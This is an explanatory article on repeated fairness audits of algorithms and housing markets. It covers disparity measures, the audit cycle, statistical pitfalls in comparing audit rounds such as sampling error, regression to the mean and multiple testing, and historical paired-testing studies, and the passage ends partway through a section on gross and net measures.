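# Repeated fairness audits: measuring whether a correction reduced discrimination

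## What a fairness audit measures and what a second round adds

A fairness audit systematically measures how differently a system treats groups of people, such as women and men, or applicants of different races. The system may be software that ranks job applicants, a lender's scoring rules, or the landlords of a city. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing in general as the systematic evaluation of a system, often to determine whether it satisfies criteria set beforehand. In a fairness audit, the criterion concerns a disparity, which is the measured difference between groups in an outcome or an error rate. Auditors report the disparity as a gap in percentage points or as a ratio.

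Since the 1970s, social scientists have used "audit study" to mean a field experiment in which matched testers apply for the same home or job. Computer scientists adopted the word "audit" but use it more broadly. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that people had come to apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Two reports called audits may therefore contain quite different measurements.

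A single audit measures disparity at one date. The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the system, may then make a correction, which is a change such as retraining a model, dropping a rule, redesigning a form or instructing staff. Somebody has to measure again to learn whether the correction helped. The baseline audit is the measurement before the correction, and a re-audit is a later measurement for comparison with the baseline. An audit round is one complete measurement with a stated date and method. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives measuring the effect of an intervention as one reason to test. It also warns against treating a passed test as a certificate that the system is fair.

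### Who carries out an audit, and what they can see

An operator's own staff have the most access. They can inspect the code, the training data and the records of past decisions, and sometimes they know how those decisions turned out. But they work for the party with the most to lose. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Google, which dismissed in-house researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and reports that Facebook had suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias.

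A hired auditor works within a contract. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised a favourable review by the auditing firm ORCAA. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, the review covered only one test for early-career candidates. ORCAA examined neither the code nor the training data, although HireVue said it had set no limits on access. Non-disclosure agreements cover almost all reports of this kind, which makes it hard for another auditor to repeat the audit.

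Regulators can have legal powers that nobody else has. Cen and Alur give the example of Europe's data protection authorities, which have broad authority to test for compliance. But regulators tend to lack staff. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2022, called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, and Raji and colleagues read this as recognition of the shortage.

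Researchers, journalists and campaign groups often audit systems without the operator's consent. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes these audits as typically having little data and little access to the model, with anything more depending on the operator's goodwill. To gather more data, auditors write programs that pose as users, known as sock puppets, or recruit volunteers who share what a platform shows them. They can usually publish what they find and repeat the measurement a year later without asking permission.

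The terms for these arrangements are used inconsistently. Cen and Alur count both regulators and journalists as third-party auditors. Raji and colleagues note that the work of journalists and academics is not conventionally considered an "audit", and that some people would call a paid consultant a "third party". It is more useful to ask who paid for the audit, who chose its scope and who could stop its publication than to rely on these labels.

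Auditors can have different levels of access to the software itself. With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and reads the outputs. With access to the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, the auditor can also look inside the model. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They argue that any auditor should have at least black-box access.

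Query access may be most of what an auditor needs to measure a gap between two groups. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of varying size. An automated auditor, also a small neural network, then estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries, with varying access to the classifier's internals. Extra queries and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. These were toy models with five input features, so the result suggests which resources help more but is little guide to how much of each a real audit needs. In a companion experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the internals was then decisive. Repeated audits are arguably more exposed to this sort of trick, since the operator knows the test by the second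 round.

### Treatment, outcomes and errors

An auditor can use a paired test to see how a system treats cases that are identical except for one feature. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes how Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers in pairs to about 150 car dealerships, with a common script, similar clothes and similar rented cars. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Since the testers behaved alike, differences in how they bargained are a poor explanation for the gap. But real buyers differ in dress and manner, and the test misses any penalty dealers impose for those differences, so the result is arguably a lower bound on the discrimination that real buyers face.

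Another approach is to compare outcomes between the actual groups of applicants, such as the shares of women and men who got an interview. This requires no matched pairs, and it includes differences that a paired test would hold constant. But an auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether it came from the system, the applicant pool, or an earlier step such as where the employer advertised.

Measuring error rates also requires knowing the correct answer for each case. The same chapter cites a 2016 study of langid.py, a widely used tool for identifying the language of a text. The tool classified 13.2 percent of tweets in African-American English as non-English, compared with 7.6 percent of tweets in the English more typical of white users. It worked less well for one group, which can happen even if identical tweets are always treated the same. Vecchione and colleagues consider such gaps different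 in kind from the discriminatory treatment that social scientists test for.

A correction can fix one of these and leave the others unchanged. An employer that removes names from applications may stop treating identical CVs differently but still interview far fewer women than men.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims for investigation, and 100 people from each of two groups submit one claim each. The agency later checks all 200 claims, so it knows which ones contained an error.

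| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the claim, software flags it | 30 | 12 |
| Error in the claim, software does not flag it | 20 | 8 |
| Claim correct, software flags it | 10 | 4 |
| Claim correct, software does not flag it | 40 | 76 |
| All claimants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags. The system flags 40 of 100 people in group A, so the selection rate for that group is 40 percent, and the rate for group B is 16 percent.

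New York City's rule on hiring software, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In this example the ratio is 16/40, or 0.40. In hiring, a group with a low ratio is at a disadvantage, but here selection means an investigation, so 0.40 means that group A carries the heavier burden.

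The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the software flagged. It is 20 percent in group A (10 of 50) and 5 percent in group B (4 of 80).

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whose claims were correct. It is 25 percent in both groups (10 of 40 in group A and 4 of 16 in group B).

So a blameless claimant in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B. Yet an investigator who opens a flagged file finds a blameless claimant one time in four, whichever group the file comes from. There is no slip in the arithmetic. Write p for the share of a group's claims that contain an error, which is 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and TPR (true positive rate) for the share of those errors that the software catches, which is 60 percent in both. With FPR for the false positive rate and FDR for the false discovery rate, the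 four quantities obey

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

This gives a false positive rate of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20 for group A and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same FDR and TPR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites several earlier works for the more general result that equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal reliability of the system's positive decisions cannot all hold at once. They can if p is the same in both groups. An operator that does not choose a measure before the baseline audit can therefore wait for the re-audit and report whichever measure improved.

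The measures also differ in how hard they are to obtain. The agency can calculate the false discovery rate once it knows the truth about the 56 flagged claims, which its investigators will establish anyway. The false positive rate also requires the truth about the other 144, which an agency may never check. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats this as the selective labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The agency could investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, but that would trouble people whom it has no reason to suspect.

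### The audit cycle

Hospitals have an established clinical audit cycle. Ishak, Mazonakis and colleagues (2026) describe its five stages in *Infectious diseases specialists as clinical auditors*: select a topic, define standards, measure current practice, compare it with the standards, then make a change and re-audit. Fairness audits can follow much the same cycle.

| Step | Question to answer | In the benefits example |
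|---|---|---|
| Baseline audit | How large is the disparity, between whom, and on which measure? | False positive rates of 20 and 5 percent, a gap of 15 points |
| Diagnosis | What produces the disparity? | One rule flags every claim with irregular income, and irregular income is more common in group A |
| Correction | What change would remove that cause, and who bears the cost? | The agency drops the rule |
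| Re-audit | Has the disparity changed, under the same method? | Rates of 10 and 5 percent among new claimants, a gap of 5 points |
| Decision | Should the operator keep the change, revise it or withdraw the system, and when is the next round? | The agency keeps the change and looks for the source of the remaining gap |

An operator can change a system without diagnosing why it produces a gap, but the correction may then target the wrong cause. In the car study, the evidence pointed to the dealers themselves as the main source of the price difference, more than to the owners of the dealerships or to other customers. A correction aimed at the owners' preferences would therefore probably have missed the main cause.

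A re-audit depends on using the same method as the first audit. *Nursing Care in Peripheral Intravenous Catheter (PIVC)*, a hospital protocol, prescribes a baseline audit, three months of changes and then a follow-up audit with the same checklist. Similarly, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that practitioners who test generative AI want to rerun the attack that exposed a failure after the fix and compare the results. They can do this only if the first auditor kept the whole procedure as well as the findings.

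With software there is a further option. The operator can keep the old version and run it beside the new one. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare an updated model with its unchanged predecessor on the same fresh cases. For a single period their measure comes down to

D = 100 × (|g_new| − |g_old|),

where g is the difference between the two groups' rates under each version, as a proportion, and D is in percentage points. A negative D means that the new version has the smaller gap. Both versions face the same people, so a shift in who applies between the rounds cannot pass for an effect of the update.

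Ceross and Zhu also want each group's own rate reported beside the gap, because a gap can close without anyone being treated better. The benefits agency could have closed its gap by raising the rate at which it flagged blameless claimants in group B to 20 percent, the same as in group A. This approach, called levelling down, would have put 12 more people under investigation and helped nobody in group A.

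Some writers call this kind of audit cycle "closed-loop", a term from control engineering. According to IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems*, the controller in such a system compares the measured output with a target and uses the difference to adjust the next input, much as a thermostat does with a boiler. The term has spread to medicine. *Effectiveness of a Structured Educational Intervention on Healthcare Providers' Knowledge*, from a teaching hospital in Sudan, uses it for a test of staff knowledge, followed by a training course and a second test with the same tool.

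Unlike a thermostat, which acts on every reading, an operator can read an audit and do nothing, and The Markup found no guarantee that companies fix what auditors report. Most of the literature uses the terms "follow-up audit", "re-audit" or "continuous auditing". *AuditMAI* (2024) traces continuous auditing to finance, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) defines it as ongoing automatic assessment in place of scheduled rounds.

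### From a lower number to less discrimination

The agency's gap fell from 15 points to 5. Four inferences stand between that fall and the conclusion that discrimination fell.

1. The fall is larger than chance differences between two samples of people would readily produce, which is a matter for statistical tests.
2. The correction caused the fall, and nothing else that changed between the two rounds accounts for it.
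3. The number tracks the harm, so that a lower figure means less unjustified disadvantage for the people concerned.
4. The result still describes the system in use at the time when someone relies on it.

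## How to tell whether two rounds really differ

### The sampling error of a change

Almost every audit round uses a sample. If an auditor tests 500 applicants from each group, a different 500 would have produced slightly different selection rates, so the gap can change between rounds even if the system has not. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a rate p measured on n people, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

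A gap combines two rates. A change in the gap combines four, because there are two groups in each of two rounds. If every round draws fresh people, the variances add up:

SE = √[ p_A1(1 − p_A1)/n_A1 + p_B1(1 − p_B1)/n_B1 + p_A2(1 − p_A2)/n_A2 + p_B2(1 − p_B2)/n_B2 ],

where A and B are the groups, and 1 and 2 are the baseline audit and the re-audit. Suppose an employer tests 500 people per group in each round.

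| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 40% | 10 | 3.1 | 3.9 to 16.1 |
| Re-audit | 48% | 43% | 5 | 3.1 | −1.2 to 11.2 |
| Fall in the gap | | | 5 | 4.4 | −3.7 to 13.7 |

A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if its 95% interval excludes zero. The employer could truthfully report a significant disparity before the correction and no significant disparity after it. But the change in the gap, shown in the last row, is what matters, and the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point increase to a 14-point decrease.

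This mistake is common and well documented. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a leading political scientist and a psychologist both making it within a couple of weeks. Suppose the employer's true gap was about 6 points all along. Each round of this size would then have an even chance of a significant result. For employers that act only after a significant baseline, the disparity would seem to disappear at the re-audit half the time, even if their corrections did nothing.

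The same error arises when an auditor tests a corrected system and a comparison system separately and finds a significant fall in only one. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* reports that this method's false alarm rate can be as high as 50 percent. If both gaps really fell by the same amount, and each test has an even chance of detecting the fall, exactly one test will be significant half the time.

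Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. The employer's two rounds had a power of only about 20 percent to detect a true fall of 5 points. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for a single gap, which extends to a change:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the four p(1 − p) terms) / (change to detect)².

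The constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. In this example the formula gives about 3,100 people per group per round, or 12,400 in all. Detecting the original 10-point gap with the same power would have required about 385 per group. The requirement per group is eight times as large because the effect is half the size, which quadruples the sample, and because the comparison uses four estimated rates instead of two, which doubles it again.

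These figures assume groups of equal size. If the employer had tested the same total number of people in each round, but with 900 from group A and 100 from group B, the standard error of the change would have been 7.4 points instead of 4.4. Error rates also require larger samples than selection rates, since only some of the people tested count towards them. For a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that an audit of true positive rates needed around 1.6 times as many people as an audit of selection rates.

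Small groups also make the measured gap larger on average, as well as less certain. Suppose a system selects half of each of two groups in the long run. Audits that test ten people from each group will find a gap of about 18 percentage points on average, purely by chance. With 1,000 people from each, the average is under 2 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same effect inflates common measures of disparity across many groups, including the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated group. When they corrected for it in a standard income dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer were. An operator that collects more data for its re-audit can therefore report a smaller gap even if the system hasn't changed.

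### Reusing the same test items

Running the old and new versions of a system on the same applications, as Ceross and Zhu do, also reduces the sampling error. An auditor can store the applications from the baseline audit and reuse them for this. Most applications will get the same answer from both, so the luck of having drawn strong or weak applicants largely cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two scores on the same items as

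SE_paired = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ ),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results, item by item. If r were 0.8 within each group, the employer's standard error would fall from 4.4 points to 2.0, and the interval for the improvement would run from about 1 to 9 points. That would be reasonable evidence of a fall, with no extra applicants.

The benefit of pairing varies a lot. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared the accuracy of image models on original and altered pictures. Pairing cut the standard error of the change by about 40 percent for digital alterations, but by less than 10 percent in the harshest condition, where little variation in the models' accuracy remained. Since pairing requires nothing extra, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it for comparisons between language models in general.

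An auditor also has to allow for answers that aren't independent. If 50 CVs each go out under 20 different names, the 1,000 answers amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent ones. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the shared passages. Language models add randomness because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from easy to hard, asking each question twice and averaging the answers reduces the variance by a third. More repetition can reduce it by at most two thirds in total, because it doesn't remove the variance from the choice of questions.

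The main risk in reusing test applications is that the operator, having seen them, may tune the correction to them, deliberately or not, and leave everyone else's treatment unchanged. The old applications may also stop resembling current ones. A sensible compromise is to keep the old applications secret and add a fresh sample in each round. If the gap closes on the old applications but not on the new ones, the operator has probably tuned the correction to the test.

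### Regression to the mean

Operators and regulators tend to correct the systems with the worst baseline results. A measured gap is partly a lasting feature of the system and partly luck, so a system with one of the largest gaps has probably had bad luck as well as a real problem. That bad luck is unlikely to recur in full, so the gap would probably shrink somewhat even without a correction. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the parallel of a student with an extremely high midterm score, who will on average do less well in the final exam without having become less able.

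The expected size of this effect follows from a simple formula:

expected second gap = average gap + reliability × (first gap − average gap).

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured gaps that comes from lasting differences between systems. Suppose that employers in a city have an average gap of 4 points, one has a measured gap of 12 points, and the reliability is 0.6. That employer's expected gap at the re-audit is 4 + 0.6 × (12 − 4) = 8.8 points, even if it changes nothing. If it makes a correction and the re-audit finds a gap of 8 points, the best estimate of the correction's effect is a reduction of 0.8 points, not the full 4-point drop between the audits.

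Francis Galton first described regression to the mean in the heights of parents and children. In the example in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, parents who are 2 inches taller than average have children who are 1.4 inches taller than average. Whole groups also regress to the mean, and *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, people easily mistake this for the effect of a programme.

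A larger baseline audit reduces the problem. Suppose sampling error is the only source of luck. A reliability of 0.6 with 500 people per group then implies that employers' true gaps have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. With 2,000 people per group, reliability would rise to about 0.86, and the expected second gap would be 10.9 points instead of 8.8. Auditors can also audit twice before making any correction, using the first round to choose which systems to correct and the second as the baseline. The luck that got a system chosen then does not affect the comparison.

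### Comparison groups and stronger designs

Regression to the mean is only one of the things that can move a gap between rounds. The job market may change, or a newspaper story may make every employer more careful. Difference-in-differences deals with these by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = (change in the corrected group) − (change in the comparison group).

Suppose the gap at corrected employers falls from 12 points to 7, while the gap at other employers, which also started at 12, falls to 9 without a correction. The first gap fell by 5 points and the second by 3, so the estimated effect of the correction is a 2-point reduction. The comparison employers need equally bad baselines because regression to the mean should then affect both groups about equally. They also need to have been measured in the baseline round. Amazon and Kairos, for example, had no baseline when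 they entered a re-audit of face analysis software.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the correction, both groups' gaps would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so auditors usually check whether the gaps moved together in earlier rounds. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) notes that matching earlier trends are consistent with the assumption but do not prove it, because trends can match before a correction and diverge afterwards. In a fairness audit, for example, an employer that volunteers for a correction may have just appointed a new head of recruitment, whose other changes would also affect the gap.

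A comparison group also adds noise, because the estimate then involves eight rates. With 500 people for each rate, the standard error rises from 4.4 points to 6.3. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 6,200 people per group, per round, on each side of the comparison.

Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends. If a lottery decides which branches of a bank get the correction first, then apart from the correction the two sets of branches differ only by chance, which ordinary standard errors already account for. Researchers have run such randomised trials with landlords. A software operator can do it easily by sending a random half of its users to the new version.

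An operator that is unwilling to withhold a correction from anyone for long can introduce it at a few offices each month, in random order, so that the offices still waiting serve as the comparison group. The auditor should avoid comparing offices corrected late with those corrected early, since the early ones may still be adjusting. If one system serves everybody and changes overnight, there may be no comparison group. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* advises researchers without one to present their conclusions as tentative.

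### When the gap shrinks and the ratio gets worse

A gap and a ratio calculated from the same rates can move in opposite directions.

| | Baseline | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 10% | 2% |
| Group B selected | 5% | 0.9% |
| Gap | 5 points | 1.1 points |
| Ratio of selection rates (B to A) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ratio of rejection rates (A to B) | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap has shrunk by more than three quarters, mostly because the system now selects very few people. Group B's selection rate is lower relative to group A's than it was before. In the last row, the ratio of rejections has improved while the ratio of selections has worsened. All of these figures are correct. The ratio of selection rates seems more informative about who gets a scarce place, and the gap about how many people the disparity affects. If the auditor also reports each group's own rate, as Ceross and Zhu recommend,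 readers can calculate the ratio or the gap themselves.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives a real example from loans to agricultural businesses. Before a correction, the model flagged partnerships as likely defaulters 0.65 times as often as corporations. Afterwards it flagged them 1.04 times as often, which is close to parity, but the gap between the most-flagged and least-flagged business types rose from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The two measures disagree partly because the ratio covers only two of the business types. But the model had also gone from flagging about 2 percent of each type to flagging between 16 and 19 percent, when only 5 percent of the loans defaulted.

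The choice of scale affects difference-in-differences too. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another. Suppose the corrected employers' gap falls from 12 points to 8, while the comparison gap falls from 6 to 3. If both gaps would have fallen by the same number of points without the correction, the corrected employers' gap would have ended at 9, so the correction reduced it by 1 point. If both would have fallen by the same proportion, it would have ended at 6, so the correction increased it by 2 points. The data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

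### Changes in the test, the people and the labels

A re-audit can also differ from the baseline because the auditor changed the method, even slightly. Narla evaluated the same law school data with two sets of preparation steps, one of which removed race from the model's inputs. The same type of model had a corrected gap of 3.0 points in one version and 1.4 in the other. If an auditor has to change the method, it is best to run both the old and new methods for one round to show how much of the difference comes from the change.

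The people in the audit can change as well. A public employment agency in Barcelona shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men for full-time jobs, and 12.1 percent of women and 11.7 percent of men for part-time jobs. Suppose those four rates stay fixed while the share of vacancies that are full-time falls from 80 percent to 20 percent. The overall gap would shrink from 2.2 percentage points to 0.3, even though treatment within each type of job had not changed. An auditor can guard against this by reporting the gap for each type of job, or by weighting the re-audit to match the baseline mix of jobs.

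The system may change during a round. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. They propose that an auditor estimate the current gap and identify which of the operator's possible updates would leave it unchanged.

Many auditors do not know people's race or gender, and infer them from names, addresses or photographs. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the inference is wrong for 20 percent of each. Each measured group then contains some members of the other, and a true gap of 10 points shows up as 6. If the re-audit uses a method that is wrong for 30 percent, the same true gap shows up as 4. The disparity would appear to have fallen by a third only because the labels were worse. In simulations with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) found that larger samples reduced the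 sampling error but not the bias from faulty inference. For very small groups, though, sampling error will probably be the bigger problem.

A last source of false improvement is the choice of measure. If an operator calculates ten independent measures after a correction that did nothing, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 40 percent. Real measures overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but the operator may still be tempted to report the best one. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, model an analyst who can repeat a test as often as they like and report a single result. Their procedure uses one part of the data to find a fairer algorithm and another part to test it, repeats this over many random splits, and reports the median p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme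 if there were no real improvement.) They prove that this gives the analyst less room to manipulate the result than a single split does, but the procedure does not prevent the analyst from switching between measures.

### Testing again and again

Every additional round is another chance of a false alarm. If a system is perfectly fair and an auditor tests it in five independent rounds at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one significant disparity is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. An auditor who tests accumulating data every week, and stops as soon as the result is significant, also raises the chance of a false alarm.

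One solution is to make each successive test stricter, for example by using a 2.5 percent level for the first, 1.25 percent for the second and so on. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, but real disparities take longer to detect. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a sequential test, which is designed for repeated looks at incoming data. In a simplified version, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before looking at each pair of decisions, one from each group, the auditor bets half the stake that group A will do better.

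- If the system selects only the person from group A, the stake grows by half.
- If it selects only the person from group B, the stake falls by half.
- If both get the same result, the stake stays as it is.

With a fair system, wins and losses are equally likely, so the stake does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The auditor can therefore check the results after every decision and stop at any time, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent. The full method also adjusts the size and direction of each bet using past results. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues found that their test almost always detected unfairness sooner than repeated conventional tests with the same false alarm rate.

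This test is designed to detect a gap, but a re-audit is supposed to show that a gap has gone. Failing to find a disparity may only mean that there was too little data. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might reverse the burden of proof and treat the system as unfair until the data show that its gap is below a set tolerance.

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested a sequential method that can reach either verdict or none. They audited models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and the auditor saw only the models' yes-or-no decisions. They ran each audit 20 times, with a tolerance of 5 points and a budget of 4,000 queries. All the models below violated the tolerance.

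| Measure and data | True gap (points) | Runs that found the violation | Inconclusive runs | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, Adult dataset | 17.2 | 100% | 0% | 191 |
| Selection rates, California census survey | 9.2 | 75% | 25% | 2,349 |
| True positive rates, Adult dataset | 8.2 | 30% | 70% | 2,492 |
| True positive rates, Adult dataset | 7.5 | 20% | 80% | 2,751 |

The method saved a lot of work on large violations but usually failed to settle the smaller ones. A conventional test that used all 3,362 available cases got the last two right every time. But the researchers had calculated the true gap from those same cases, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also treat their stopping rules as working thresholds, without a proven error rate. One model with a true gap of 0.9 points, which was within the tolerance, still failed the audit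 in 10 percent of runs.

Successful corrections make this difficulty worse. In Chugg and colleagues' formula for tests with a tolerance, the number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the gap and the tolerance. If a correction reduces a gap from 17 points to 7.5, the distance from a 5-point tolerance falls from 12 points to 2.5, and the re-audit needs over 20 times as many observations as the baseline did. A regulator that collects the same number of observations in both rounds should expect the first to show a clear failure and the second to be inconclusive.

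Repeated measurements also allow continuous monitoring. Narla tried CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that adds up every excess over a limit and raises an alert when the total gets too high. With a limit of 11 points and an alert when the total reaches 10, a gap that stays at 15 points adds 4 each time and triggers the alert on the third measurement. The monitor flagged nine of 21 corrected models within two steps, because the correction had never brought their gaps under the intended 10 points. The later data were all simulated, so the monitor's performance on real drift is unknown.

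### A gap that moved without a correction

A disparity can change considerably even when nobody has deliberately changed anything, as happened at Barcelona Activa, a city council agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then draw up shortlists by hand. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. Men's shortlisting rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and 1.3 percentage points higher in 2022. The audit found no record of retraining or any other deliberate intervention.

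If the agency had introduced a correction in 2019, the correction would have looked very successful in a before-and-after comparison. But over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 percent to about 9 percent, possibly because more people were applying for each vacancy. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have fallen to about 3.3 points, which accounts for over 60 percent of the actual fall in the gap. The rest suggests that women's position also improved relative to men's, but Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency was treating women better or whether different people were applying.

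Other explanations are also possible. Gender is missing from 24 percent of the records, and if that share changed over the years, that alone could have changed the gap. The data don't include qualifications or experience, and the agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts used. Sampling error is a less likely explanation with so many records, but the same person can appear in many pairings, so the data contain less independent information than the number of records suggests.

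A single overall figure would also have hidden most of the disparity. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Yet across the whole period, their shortlisting rate was 0.76 times that of men for full-time jobs and 0.79 times for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000. An agency that re-audited only its hiring totals would have found nothing to correct and could not have noticed if these disparities grew.

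### Do corrections work best where the disparity is largest?

Narla applied one correction to models in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. The correction gives each group its own threshold for a positive decision and does not change the model. The gap narrowed in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset with a baseline gap above 20 points, but widened in three of the four with a baseline gap below 5 points. Narla concludes that operators should check how large the gap is before applying such a correction, because it may create a gap where there was hardly any.

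Regression to the mean can't explain the biggest improvements, although it would produce the same pattern of large gaps falling and small ones rising. The average baseline gap across all 21 combinations was about 26 points. Regression should have pulled the law school models, which started at 33 to 35 points, part of the way towards that average, but they fell to between 1 and 3 points. One of the models predicting students' results started below the average, at 21 points, and fell to 1. Narla also scored each model on the same test records before and after the correction, which means much of the luck in drawing those records should have affected both measurements.

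The nine improvements are weaker evidence than they appear, since five of them come from the law school data, which Narla evaluated twice. However, most of the failures seem to result from faulty measurement. The criminal justice test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these tiny groups determined the reported gaps. After Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 records, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 combinations. It also narrowed in the remaining one when the thresholds came from data that the model had not trained on.

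Chance is a much more plausible explanation when the initial disparity is low. A gap of half a point has almost no room to fall, so nearly any disturbance will widen it. In the agricultural loan data, which supply two of the three cases of harm, the correction also raised the share of businesses flagged from about 2 percent to around 17 percent. Rates near 17 percent vary more from sample to sample than rates near 2 percent. That alone would make the average chance gap between identically treated groups about 2.7 times as large, and the larger of the two observed gaps grew 3.4 times. All four low-disparity combinations come from just two datasets.

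A direct test would sort the models into high and low disparity using one sample and measure the effect of the correction on another. It would also need a set of uncorrected models that go through both measurements.

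## Repeated tests of landlords and employers since the 1970s

The US government has measured discrimination by landlords and estate agents in four national studies, dated 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. All four used paired tests, in which two people who differ in race or ethnicity ask about the same kind of home. According to Vecchione and colleagues, American civic organisations and researchers had used the same method in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination that was still legal. These groups had to rely on persuasion, and some met the people they had tested to discuss the results.

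After the Fair Housing Act of 1968, tests could also serve as evidence in court. In *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, Turner and James (2015) distinguish these enforcement tests from research tests. An enforcement test is meant to build a case against a particular landlord, and testers can adapt the procedure to the circumstances. In a research test, they follow a rigid script with a random sample of landlords, and in recent studies nobody may use the results in court against any of them. Each national study also drew a new sample, so the series can show that the market changed, but not whether a landlord who discriminated in 1989 had stopped by 2000.

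### Four national studies with four designs

In each test, a white tester and a minority tester separately contact the same agent. The researchers give them similar incomes and households on paper, so that both clearly qualify for the home. Each tester then records what the agent offered and showed, without talking to the other tester. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) compares the four designs.

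| Study | Tests | Metropolitan areas | Minority testers | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3,264 | 40 | Black | One sample of newspaper advertisements; testers asked for a type of home; fixed order of visits |
| 1989 | 3,800 | 25 | Black, Hispanic | New newspaper sample every week; testers asked about a specific home; random order |
| 2000 | 4,600 | 23 | Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American | Similar to 1989, with extra sources of advertisements |
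| 2012 | 8,047 | 28 | Black, Hispanic, Asian | Online advertisements; testers also recorded their treatment by phone and email |

Some of these changes could have altered the results even if discrimination had stayed the same. For example, an apartment may be rented between two visits, which puts the second tester at a disadvantage. In 1977, Black testers always went first when renting, and white testers always went first when buying. If the order mattered, the 1977 study understated discrimination against Black renters and overstated it against Black buyers. Declines measured from 1977 would then look too small for renters and too large for buyers.

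The first three studies recorded only what happened after both testers had appeared in person. Critics objected that agents might be screening out minority callers by phone, so the 2012 study also recorded the phone stage. It found little difference at that stage, except that Black buyers were 2.4 percentage points less likely than white buyers to get an appointment.

### Gross and net measures

The gross measure of discrimination is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. In the 2012 rental tests, agents favoured the white tester over the Black tester in 28.4 percent of cases and the Black tester in 19.6 percent, so the net measure was 8.8 points.

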